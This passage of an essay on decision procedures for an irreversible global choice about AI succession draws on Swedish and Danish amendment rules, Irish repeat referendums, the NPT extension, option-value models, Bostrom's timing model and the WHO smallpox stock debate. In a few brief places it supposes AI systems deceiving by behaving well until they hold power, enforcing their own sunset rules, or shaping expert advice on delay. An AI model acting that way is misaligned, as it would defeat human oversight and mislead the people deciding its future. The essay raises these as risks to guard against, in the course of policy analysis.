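2. Within 15 days of that vote, a tenth of the members can call for a referendum on the pending amendment. If a third of the members support the call, the referendum takes place on election day, according to Legislationline's *The Instrument of Government of Sweden*. Voters can reject the amendment this way, but cannot adopt it.
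3. The newly elected Riksdag votes on the identical text and can only accept it or turn it down.

The Riksdag's *The Constitution* says the procedure is meant to prevent hasty decisions that limit people's rights, and to let voters take a position. A party that wins one election cannot rewrite the constitution until after the next election.

An election is an imprecise way to ask voters about an amendment, however. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* lists seven sets of amendments left for the parliament elected in September 2026. One combines a right to abortion with wider powers to limit freedom of association and citizenship. A Swede who wanted only the abortion right had no way to show it with a vote that also helped choose a government. Operation Dismantle made the same complaint about elections in Canada. A referendum would have helped, but Sweden has never held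 one on a pending amendment.

Another of the seven would make the procedure stricter from 1 April 2027. At least half of all members (175 of 349) would have to support an amendment the first time and two thirds (233) the second time, according to the Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts*. This change is itself subject to the old rule, which requires only a simple majority each time. A narrow majority can therefore impose a two-thirds rule on later, larger majorities, and a world body that set a high threshold for AI succession would have to defend doing something similar.

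Denmark adds a compulsory referendum. After parliament passes an amendment, the government must call an election if it wants to proceed, so a temporary majority in parliament is not enough. If the new parliament passes the text unchanged, voters decide within six months. International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid* reproduces the rule, which requires a majority of those voting and yes votes from at least 40% of the electorate. The 40% requirement prevents an amendment from passing only because most people stayed at home.

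The second condition can stop popular changes. In 1939, when the minimum was 45%, about 92% of Danish voters approved a new constitution, but they made up only 44.5% of the electorate. The proposal failed, and Denmark kept its upper house until 1953, when a referendum to abolish it passed with the support of 45.8% of the electorate. After its early years, the Danish constitution was amended only in 1866, 1915, 1920 and 1953, according to *The Constitution* (2020), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of Danish politics.

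In a world referendum with 5.8 billion eligible voters, the Danish rule would require about 2.3 billion yes votes. If turnout matched India's 66%, roughly 61% of those voting would have to say yes.

### Ireland's second votes

Ireland has twice held a second referendum on a European treaty, both times because voters had rejected it in the first. In June 2001, 54% of voters rejected the Treaty of Nice, which prepared the European Union to admit new members, on a turnout of 35%. The other EU governments then issued a declaration respecting Irish military neutrality, and the Irish government added a constitutional bar on joining a common European defence without a further referendum. In October 2002, 63% voted yes.

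The no side received about 530,000 votes both times. The yes vote doubled from about 450,000 to 906,000, so the result changed largely because more supporters turned out. This is a reasonable argument for voting again after a low turnout.

The Treaty of Lisbon followed a similar course. In 2008, 53% of Irish voters rejected it, and many of them told pollsters they had not understood it. Ireland then obtained guarantees on tax, abortion and neutrality, and a promise that every country would keep a member of the European Commission. In 2009, 67% voted yes. This time the no vote fell by more than a quarter of a million, so some people probably changed their minds. The guarantees may have persuaded them, but there had also been a financial crisis between the two votes.

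A second vote can correct a mistaken refusal, and governments could fairly argue that they were offering new terms. But they did not hold another vote on either treaty once voters had approved it. A world vote on succession that was repeated only after a refusal would reverse the Swedish and Danish rules, under which one refusal is enough to stop a change.

### The treaty that postponed its own duration

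The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some governments did not want to renounce them permanently before they knew how the treaty would work. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes the compromise, under which a conference would decide, twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, whether it should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

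The conference met in New York in 1995. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, recalls that governments were deciding how long to extend the treaty, not whether to. They considered three drafts. Canada's, which eventually had 111 sponsors, extended the treaty indefinitely. Mexico's did the same but added other measures. The third, from Indonesia and 13 other states, extended it for rolling 25-year periods, with a conference at the end of each.

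The treaty had 178 parties, so 90 votes would have been enough. Canada's draft therefore seemed sure to win, but Dhanapala (2023), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, writes that many of its sponsors also liked Mexico's draft. Governments never agreed whether to vote in secret, and staff prepared for both kinds of ballot.

Without a vote, the conference adopted a text declaring that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for this. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, call this a consensus that a majority existed, which is much less than a consensus for the extension. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Malaysia's delegate objected straight afterwards and thought a secret ballot would have gone differently. Jordan's delegate still preferred rolling periods but had deferred to the majority.

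The delay did let governments learn. By 1995 they knew that nearly every country would join the treaty, that South Africa had given up its bombs, and that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb despite being a party to the treaty. But the delay also gave the nuclear powers time to campaign. Dhanapala describes visits to almost every country, and says that collecting votes came to matter more than the arguments for indefinite extension.

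Countries that wanted disarmament gave up a strong bargaining position in return for disarmament principles, tougher five-yearly reviews and a resolution on the Middle East, but only the treaty's extension was legally binding. A Canadian ambassador, quoted by Kimball and Rydell, described the aim as "permanence with accountability". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the 2026 review, like those of 2015 and 2022, ended in deadlock, this time over Iran. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think the treaty survives with less legitimacy.

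With rolling periods, the next decision would have been due at a conference in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have had more reason to keep their promises. But a deadlock at that conference might have put the ban at risk.

A treaty against AI succession could use the same kind of clause, banning succession from the start and setting a date for governments to decide how long to keep the ban. If they later made the ban permanent, a party could still leave, as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can on three months' notice. A treaty that allowed succession and scheduled a review after 25 years would offer much weaker protection, since AIs might be making the decisions by then.

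### What waiting is worth

Waiting is most useful if people learn something that could change their decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone could develop now or later. If she waits, she may learn more about the land's value and can still build, whereas building now is irreversible. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving therefore undervalues preservation.

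In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their average will choose the irreversible option too often, because this ignores option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose an irreversible change has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −120.

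- Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average.
- Suppose people can instead wait until they know which outcome they would get, and the delay costs 5% of the gain. They go ahead only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 95 = 57.

In this example, waiting is better by 45 on average. It reduces the gain from 100 to 95 in 60% of cases, an average reduction of 3, but avoids an average loss of 48. Waiting would be worthwhile unless it destroyed more than 80% of the gain.

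Waiting loses its advantage if people learn nothing in the meantime, because they would then face the same gamble for a smaller prize. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 120 = 9, less than the 12 from acting now.

Real research would fall between these cases. If a study has probability q of giving the right answer, whichever outcome is true, and people act on the result, waiting is worth 105q − 48. This exceeds 12 when q is above about 57%, so a study only slightly more accurate than a coin toss would justify the delay.

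This result depends on the bad outcome being irreversible. If people could act now and undo a bad outcome at a total loss of 5, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58, slightly more than waiting.

It is hard to know whether a delay could bring even a 57% reliable answer about succession. Researchers might learn whether AI systems are conscious, whether they accept correction and how well they handle smaller responsibilities. But a deceptive AI might behave well until it had power, in which case people would learn very little from decades of good conduct. Some people also object to succession however well the AIs would govern, and experiments are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

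A delay can protect people from a decision made in panic or excitement even if nobody investigates anything in the meantime, but it can protect them from a mistaken belief only if they use the time to test that belief. The World Health Assembly, for example, has repeatedly postponed destroying the last smallpox virus stocks, partly to allow more research.

### Voting three times on the same mistake

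Requiring several approvals helps most if voters make different mistakes each time. Suppose succession would be a disaster, and each vote has a 30% chance of approving it anyway. If the votes are independent, the chance that three in a row approve it is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an error that leads every vote to approve the disaster, such as a false but widely believed result about AI safety. Without that error, each vote independently has a 12.5% chance of approving the disaster. A single vote still has a 30% chance of approving it, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all three votes approve it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

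| Number of votes | All must approve, independent errors | All must approve, shared error possible | One approval is enough, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% | 83% |

If there is a 20% chance of a shared error, adding votes cannot reduce the risk below 20%. The last column shows the Irish pattern, in which supporters can ask again after a no but a yes is final. Allowing three votes under this pattern makes a mistaken approval more than twice as likely as allowing only one.

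The organisers could make shared errors less likely by having different researchers prepare the evidence and different assemblies write the ballot information for each vote. But if voters relied on the same few AI models each time, three votes might be little better than one at avoiding errors.

Longer gaps also bring in new voters. After four years most voters would be the same people, while after 25 years roughly two fifths would be people who are now children or not yet born. These new voters would be less attached to the original decision, though they might have grown up with AI systems that encouraged them to confirm it.

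Repeated votes also block good proposals. If each vote had an 80% chance of approving a beneficial change, all three would approve it only 51% of the time. This risk is easier to accept for succession than for most reforms, because a later vote can reverse a refusal of succession but not an approval.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a far longer delay, the "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. People would then take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Not everyone would have to become a philosopher, and ordinary life would go on. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this.

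The argument for delay rests on option value. If civilisation could last another million years, waiting 500 years would use up 0.05% of that time. Even a small improvement in the final decision could be worth much more than the time lost.

But somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting early. If each year carried a 1% chance that a government or company broke the ban, the ban would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 61%. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that such control would take a powerful world government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". To avoid locking in one set of values, people may have to lock in the institutions that keep the debate open.

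Those institutions could also distort the debate. An authority that could keep every laboratory in the world from building a successor could probably silence critics too, and it would have an interest in concluding that more reflection was needed. It is also unclear whether people would come to agree after 500 years of discussion. If they only moved from one set of opinions to another, the delay would have little option value to offset its drawbacks.

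Someone would also need the authority to end the reflection. Everyone who had agreed to start it would be dead by then, and their descendants would still need a legitimate procedure for deciding about succession.

### What the wait costs people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues from the interests of people who already exist. He thinks superintelligence could reverse ageing and cure the diseases that kill them, and he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

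His simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if its launch succeeds. The second figure assumes that everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to about 33% if a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years.

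Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. To maximise expected years of life, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Each year of waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but more people die before they can benefit. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula puts the acceptable chance that everyone dies at 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people would wait about nine years to reach that level. If the risk fell by 50% a year, they would wait about four years, until it was 3%. If it fell by only 2% a year, they would launch at once, because the risk would fall too slowly to justify the deaths during the delay.

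Bostrom's more detailed models discount the future, account for risk aversion and include improvements in quality of life. In most of them, the best choice is still to wait for months or a few years. He thinks a pause would be most useful once developers have built the system but not yet fully deployed it, because they could then test the actual system. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder warned that selfish actors who care about their own survival should be willing to accept even more.

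These models leave out people not yet born. Bostrom notes that when future generations are counted, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely, as his 2003 work showed. He also says the 2026 paper does not by itself support any particular policy. A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he did not claim the paper's perspective was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

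The losses in these models are a reason to oppose a ban on succession, as opposed to a ban on superintelligence, only if the cures depend on giving AIs control of the future.

Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The table shows the results of his formula for different life expectancies, assuming an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

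| Years left without superintelligence | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

The people who decide when a ban ends will probably be healthier and richer than average, so they may find it easy to wait. Bostrom worries that they could postpone the launch each time the date arrives, and that a new group with its own reasons for delay might be in charge by then. Setting a fixed date for a new vote would make repeated postponement harder. Automatic permission on that date would be worse than a vote, since it would treat a failure to decide as consent.

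His comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's right to refuse. A woman with five years to live may reasonably accept an operation that has a 50% chance of killing her, but this operation would also be performed on her 20-year-old grandson, who has time to wait.

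## The World Health Assembly and the last smallpox virus stocks

For more than thirty years, governments at the World Health Organization (WHO) have put off deciding whether to destroy the last known stocks of the smallpox virus. Much less is at stake than in AI succession, but few other real global bodies have faced a choice that was meant to be irreversible and that concerned everyone.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Asher's *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (2026). A vaccination campaign ended its spread, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared it eradicated on 8 May 1980. Laboratories still had the virus, which had escaped from one in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a medical photographer.

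### The Assembly, the two laboratories and the experts

Each member state has one vote in the Assembly. Treaties and amendments to WHO's constitution need two thirds of those present and voting, and most other decisions need a simple majority. The Assembly usually works by consensus, as it did when it adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Its ordinary resolutions are recommendations, like most of the UN General Assembly's. In 1999, when WHO had 191 members, 96 votes would have been enough to call for the stocks to be destroyed, but WHO could not have forced a government to destroy them.

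After eradication, dozens of laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, as Hammond (2014) recounts in *Smallpox*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network. By the mid-1980s only two authorised repositories remained. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta holds the American stock, and the VECTOR laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia, holds the Russian one.

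Since 1999 an expert committee has advised WHO on what to do with the last stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's members come from every WHO region and oversee all research on the live virus. The committee assesses each proposed project before WHO's staff approve it. WHO-led inspectors also visit the two laboratories that hold the stocks every two years.

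### Four missed dates

A WHO committee first recommended destroying the stocks in 1986. Its successor set a deadline of 31 December 1993, but scientists raised concerns about public health and lost research, and the stocks were not destroyed by then. The successor committee then proposed 30 June 1995. WHO's Executive Board, a smaller group of states that prepares the Assembly's work, postponed its discussion of the committee's report.

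In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the last smallpox virus stocks on 30 June 1999, provided that it confirmed the decision first. The three-year wait and second decision made the process much like Sweden's procedure for changing its constitution. Governments were supposed to use the time to reach a broader consensus.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes a survey of all 191 member states, of which 79 replied. Of these, 74 favoured destroying the remaining virus stocks, one opposed it and four were undecided. Those in favour made up 94% of the replies but only 39% of the membership. WHO's own experts were less united. Five wanted the stocks destroyed by June 1999, two wanted them destroyed eventually, after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus in case it later proved useful.

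WHO's staff drafted a resolution to complete the destruction of the stocks by the end of 1999. But in April the Clinton administration announced that the United States would keep its stock, and Russia also resisted. In May the Assembly authorised both countries to keep the virus for research "up to, but not later than, 2002", according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000).

The 2002 deadline was not met either. In late 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. At the Executive Board meeting in January 2002, Japan, which had earlier led calls for destruction, supported the American position. CBS News reported that China was the only country to object, but could not block the consensus because it had no seat on the Board.

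China gave way at the Assembly in May, on condition that researchers finished quickly and a later Assembly set a new date for destroying the stocks. CBS News' *Smallpox Stocks To Survive, For Now* also reports that developing countries feared rich ones would keep the results to themselves. In response, the Assembly asked WHO to make the research available to every member. Its resolution, which the National Library of Medicine's *Smallpox* reproduces, authorised "further, temporary, retention" without an end date. Governments would set one once the research allowed them to reach consensus.

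### Reviews instead of dates

After the 2002 resolution, supporters of destroying the virus had to get a date set for it, and either holder of the stocks could withhold its agreement.

The 2005 Assembly kept the stocks and argued about genetic experiments on the virus. *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (Tanne, 2005), a BMJ article, describes no ballot despite its headline. *WHA Agrees on "Major Review" of Smallpox Virus Research* (Lim, 2007), another Third World Network article, reports that in 2006 governments again failed to set a date for destroying the stocks, mainly because the United States refused.

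At the 2007 Assembly, Lebanon, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean states, asked for a deadline for destroying the virus. South Africa, for the African states, wanted a wide-ranging review that would lead to agreement on timing. Germany, for the European Union, supported keeping the virus, as did the United States. Iran complained of "a temporary retention of almost permanent nature" and accused a minority of dragging the matter out. The compromise banned genetic engineering of the virus and ordered a major review in 2010, so that the 2011 Assembly could set the date.

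At the 2011 Assembly, Russia and the United States proposed waiting another five years before discussing a date for destroying the stocks. "Destruction will be irreversible," the Russian envoy said, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which lists the European Union, Canada, Colombia and China among the proposal's supporters. Some 20 countries, including Iran, Thailand, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, strongly objected. After two days without a deal, members postponed the question for three years, according to The Independent's *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples*.

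The American delegation claimed that 27 countries had supported its position and seven had supported Iran's, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks*. The delegation was counting speeches, and its count left out about 160 of the 193 members.

At the Executive Board in January 2014, China changed sides again and joined Iran in asking for a destruction date. Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia and now Malaysia accepted keeping the virus, and Russia and the United States argued hardest for it. Canada agreed that the virus no longer served a public health purpose, but wanted every country to certify first that it had no hidden stocks. The Assembly that May did not set a date. The 2016 Assembly asked the experts to look at research needs again and promised a full discussion in 2019.

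The discussions have since become less demanding. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) asked the Assembly only to "note" a report. Members considered extending the research by up to five years, according to WHO's *根除天花* (2024), a later report to the Executive Board. WHO's *Consolidated report by the Director-General* (2024), for the 2024 Assembly, again asked members to note what WHO had done and offered no draft decision on the virus.

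WHO's page on its expert committee says that the 2024 Assembly "endorsed" keeping the virus, with a review in 2029 or sooner. The 2025 edition of WHO's *Progress reports* describes a weaker outcome, in which members noted that the research had been useful and should continue. None of these accounts, which cover 1996 to 2024, mentions a recorded Assembly vote on destroying the virus.

### The arguments for destroying and keeping the virus

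Supporters of destroying the stocks worry first about accidents and theft. Few people under fifty have had the vaccine, and smallpox killed about 30% of those who caught it. Kenya argued in 2007 that keeping the virus for fear of terrorists would only encourage more people to acquire dangerous viruses.

They also complain that the arrangement is unfair. Only two governments control the virus, although other countries gave up their samples and some of the strains in Atlanta and Koltsovo came from those countries. In 2007 the Assembly asked WHO to report on who legally owned the strains. Iran wanted to put the stocks under global jurisdiction until they were destroyed, which would have given them a status somewhat like that of deep-seabed minerals.

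Supporters of keeping the virus reply that the two official stocks may not be the only ones. If a government or a terrorist group has a secret supply, the world will need good vaccines, drugs and tests. The older vaccines can kill a small number of recipients and are unsafe for people with weak immune systems, including many with HIV.

In 2014, staff at an American government facility in Maryland found 16 old vials that were labelled as smallpox or looked suspicious, and six of them contained live virus. The discovery showed that forgotten stocks exist, as supporters of retention had said, and that laboratories lose track of them, as opponents feared. WHO representatives later watched officials destroy the samples, so governments can at least verify the destruction of stocks they know about.

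The possibility of secret stocks is a strong reason to prepare for an outbreak, but it is a reason to keep the official stocks only if researchers need them to prepare.

### What the researchers still needed

By 2007 the expert committee had reported that live virus was no longer needed for vaccines, tests or genetic sequencing, as Lebanon reminded the Assembly. Smallpox vaccines contain a related virus called vaccinia, so manufacturers do not need variola, the smallpox virus, to make them. According to Asher, the review that WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

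In 2013 a separate group of public health experts told WHO that drug research had also advanced far enough for governments to destroy the virus. A small majority of the committee disagreed and wanted to keep the virus to finish work on drugs. According to Hammond, who campaigned for destruction, Americans cast more than a quarter of the votes, a larger share than all of Africa had. The figure matters because several committee members came from smallpox laboratories, and the committee was judging whether those laboratories should continue.

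In July 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. The committee then wanted a second drug that worked differently, in case the first failed. Most members still thought that developing one required live virus. They were divided on whether developing tests required it, and most saw no need for it in vaccine research beyond studies already approved.

Russia approved another drug in 2022, but it works much like tecovirimat. Mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, had spread around the world, and the mpox virus became resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients who took the drug for a long time. In October 2023 the committee concluded that live smallpox virus was still essential for its research programme. It warned that developing more drugs would take years, and also mentioned falling immunity and advances in biotechnology.

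The requirements kept changing, and critics can fairly say that each success led to a new reason for delay. But some of the new reasons were good. Several countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs against mpox, and doctors did see drug resistance. This is stronger evidence for the value of the research programme than for the need for live smallpox virus, since the vaccines use vaccinia.

The Assembly had also never said how much research would be enough. It could have decided in 2002 that the research would end once there were two approved drugs and a safer vaccine. Instead it made the end depend on a future consensus, so people who wanted to continue could always point to something left to do.

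### When destruction stopped being final

The Russian envoy's warning about irreversibility depended on nobody being able to recreate the virus. This was becoming doubtful even in 2011, because scientists had already published its genetic sequence. In 2015 a group advising WHO concluded that advances in synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. Researchers later reported making a related virus in a laboratory, and the 2016 Assembly discussed the timing of destruction on the understanding that someone could do the same with smallpox.

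Destroying both stocks would therefore no longer guarantee a world without the virus, which weakens the main argument for destruction. The Russian argument is also weaker, because destroying the stocks would give up less if scientists could recreate the virus in an emergency. But WHO's rules prohibit anyone from trying to produce live smallpox virus from DNA, so researchers could not count on getting it back.

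In 2014 the United States cited the possibility of synthesizing the virus as a reason to delay destroying the stocks, and campaigners suspected that it wanted an excuse to expand the research. I think this possibility is a stronger argument for better defences against smallpox than for keeping these particular stocks. Synthesis barely featured in the debates of the 1990s, but it changed what the Assembly was deciding. A decision that looks irreversible when people make it may turn out to be reversible, though it would be reckless to rely on this in advance.

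### The United States leaves WHO

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and CDC staff soon received a memo ordering them to stop working with it immediately, according to AllSides' *CDC ordered to stop working with WHO immediately* (2025). In *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), Daniel Lucey, a medical professor at Dartmouth, warned that the break with WHO could endanger the storage and inspection of the virus. In the same article, Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, argued that opening the laboratory to inspectors reduced suspicion abroad.

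The US government announced on 22 January 2026 that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO, stopped funding the organization and recalled US personnel (CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*). It left with unpaid debts that it was supposed to settle first, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that American officials would deal with WHO only as needed to complete the withdrawal.

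The inspections have continued. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to VECTOR in November 2025 and one to Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The United States therefore still let inspectors in three months after its exit, despite what its officials had announced. WHO (2026) describes the Atlanta visit as part of the regular programme that the Assembly ordered in 2007.

WHO depended on American cooperation even before the withdrawal. After an inspection in 2017, WHO (2017) stated that safe storage "remains the responsibility of CDC" and requested a plan for improvements within 30 days, but it could not impose a penalty if the plan never came. Withdrawal ends the United States' obligations and influence as a member, including its vote at the next review, but the main safeguard is still the American government's voluntary cooperation. On the two-year schedule, the next visit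 to Atlanta would be due in 2028. If the government refused it, WHO could do little except say so publicly.

### How the holders got their way

The Assembly has never formally abandoned the aim of destroying the virus, and it reaffirmed that aim in the 2007 resolution and the 2011 decision. The United States and Russia nevertheless kept their stocks. A government that wanted permanent retention only had to secure another delay each time the subject came up, without having to win the argument for keeping the virus permanently.

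The episode also shows the limits of a sunset clause, which ends a permission unless somebody renews it. The 1999 permission was due to end in 2002. If the Assembly had done nothing, the two governments would have lost WHO's approval, but their freezers would have kept running and no one else could have switched them off. A rule that AI systems lose their powers unless humans renew them would have the same weakness if only the company running the systems, or the systems themselves, could enforce it.

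In the later years, the holders can reasonably be said to have persuaded other governments and not simply overruled them. Japan changed its mind, the European Union supported retention, and by 2014 many countries thought destruction premature. This explanation is less convincing for 1999, when nearly every government that answered WHO's survey wanted the virus destroyed and the United States announced its decision before the Assembly met.

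The supporters of destruction could have asked for a ballot, which would have shown how much support each side had. They may have feared losing, or feared that if they won, the United States and Russia would refuse to comply and show that the Assembly could not enforce its decision. Nobody knows whether a clear vote would have persuaded the two countries to destroy their stocks. The Assembly did ban genetic engineering of the virus and obtain regular inspections, which suggests that its resolutions have some effect when the two countries are willing to accept them.

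### Where AI succession is different

The most important difference is that each time governments failed to agree, the virus stayed in the freezer and a later Assembly could still choose to destroy it. Keeping the virus had option value, but it also risked accidents that no later vote could have undone for the victims.

If countries similarly failed to agree on whether AI should succeed humanity, they might lose the choice, because somebody could build humanity's successors during thirty years of seeking consensus. The lack of agreement on smallpox let the American and Russian laboratories keep their virus stocks, as they wanted, but a lack of agreement on AI could let companies make the permanent changes they want.

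If an enforceable ban were in place, supporters of succession would be in Iran's position and might hear at every review that the research was promising but not quite finished. Opponents would probably welcome the delays, but they could not honestly call the ban temporary if they intended to find a new reason to extend it every five years.

Destroying the virus, like fighting a war or building a dam, would have left people able to respond if it proved a mistake, for example by vaccinating against an outbreak. The smallpox debate involved politics, but much of it concerned technical questions, such as whether drug developers needed live virus. Whether humans ought to give up control of their future is not a technical question that experts could settle in the same way.

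The World Health Assembly could not get the last known smallpox virus stocks destroyed, even though there were only two, both in government laboratories and of little commercial value. Advanced AI systems would be worth a great deal of money to their owners and could run in many places. They might also help write the expert advice on whether to wait.
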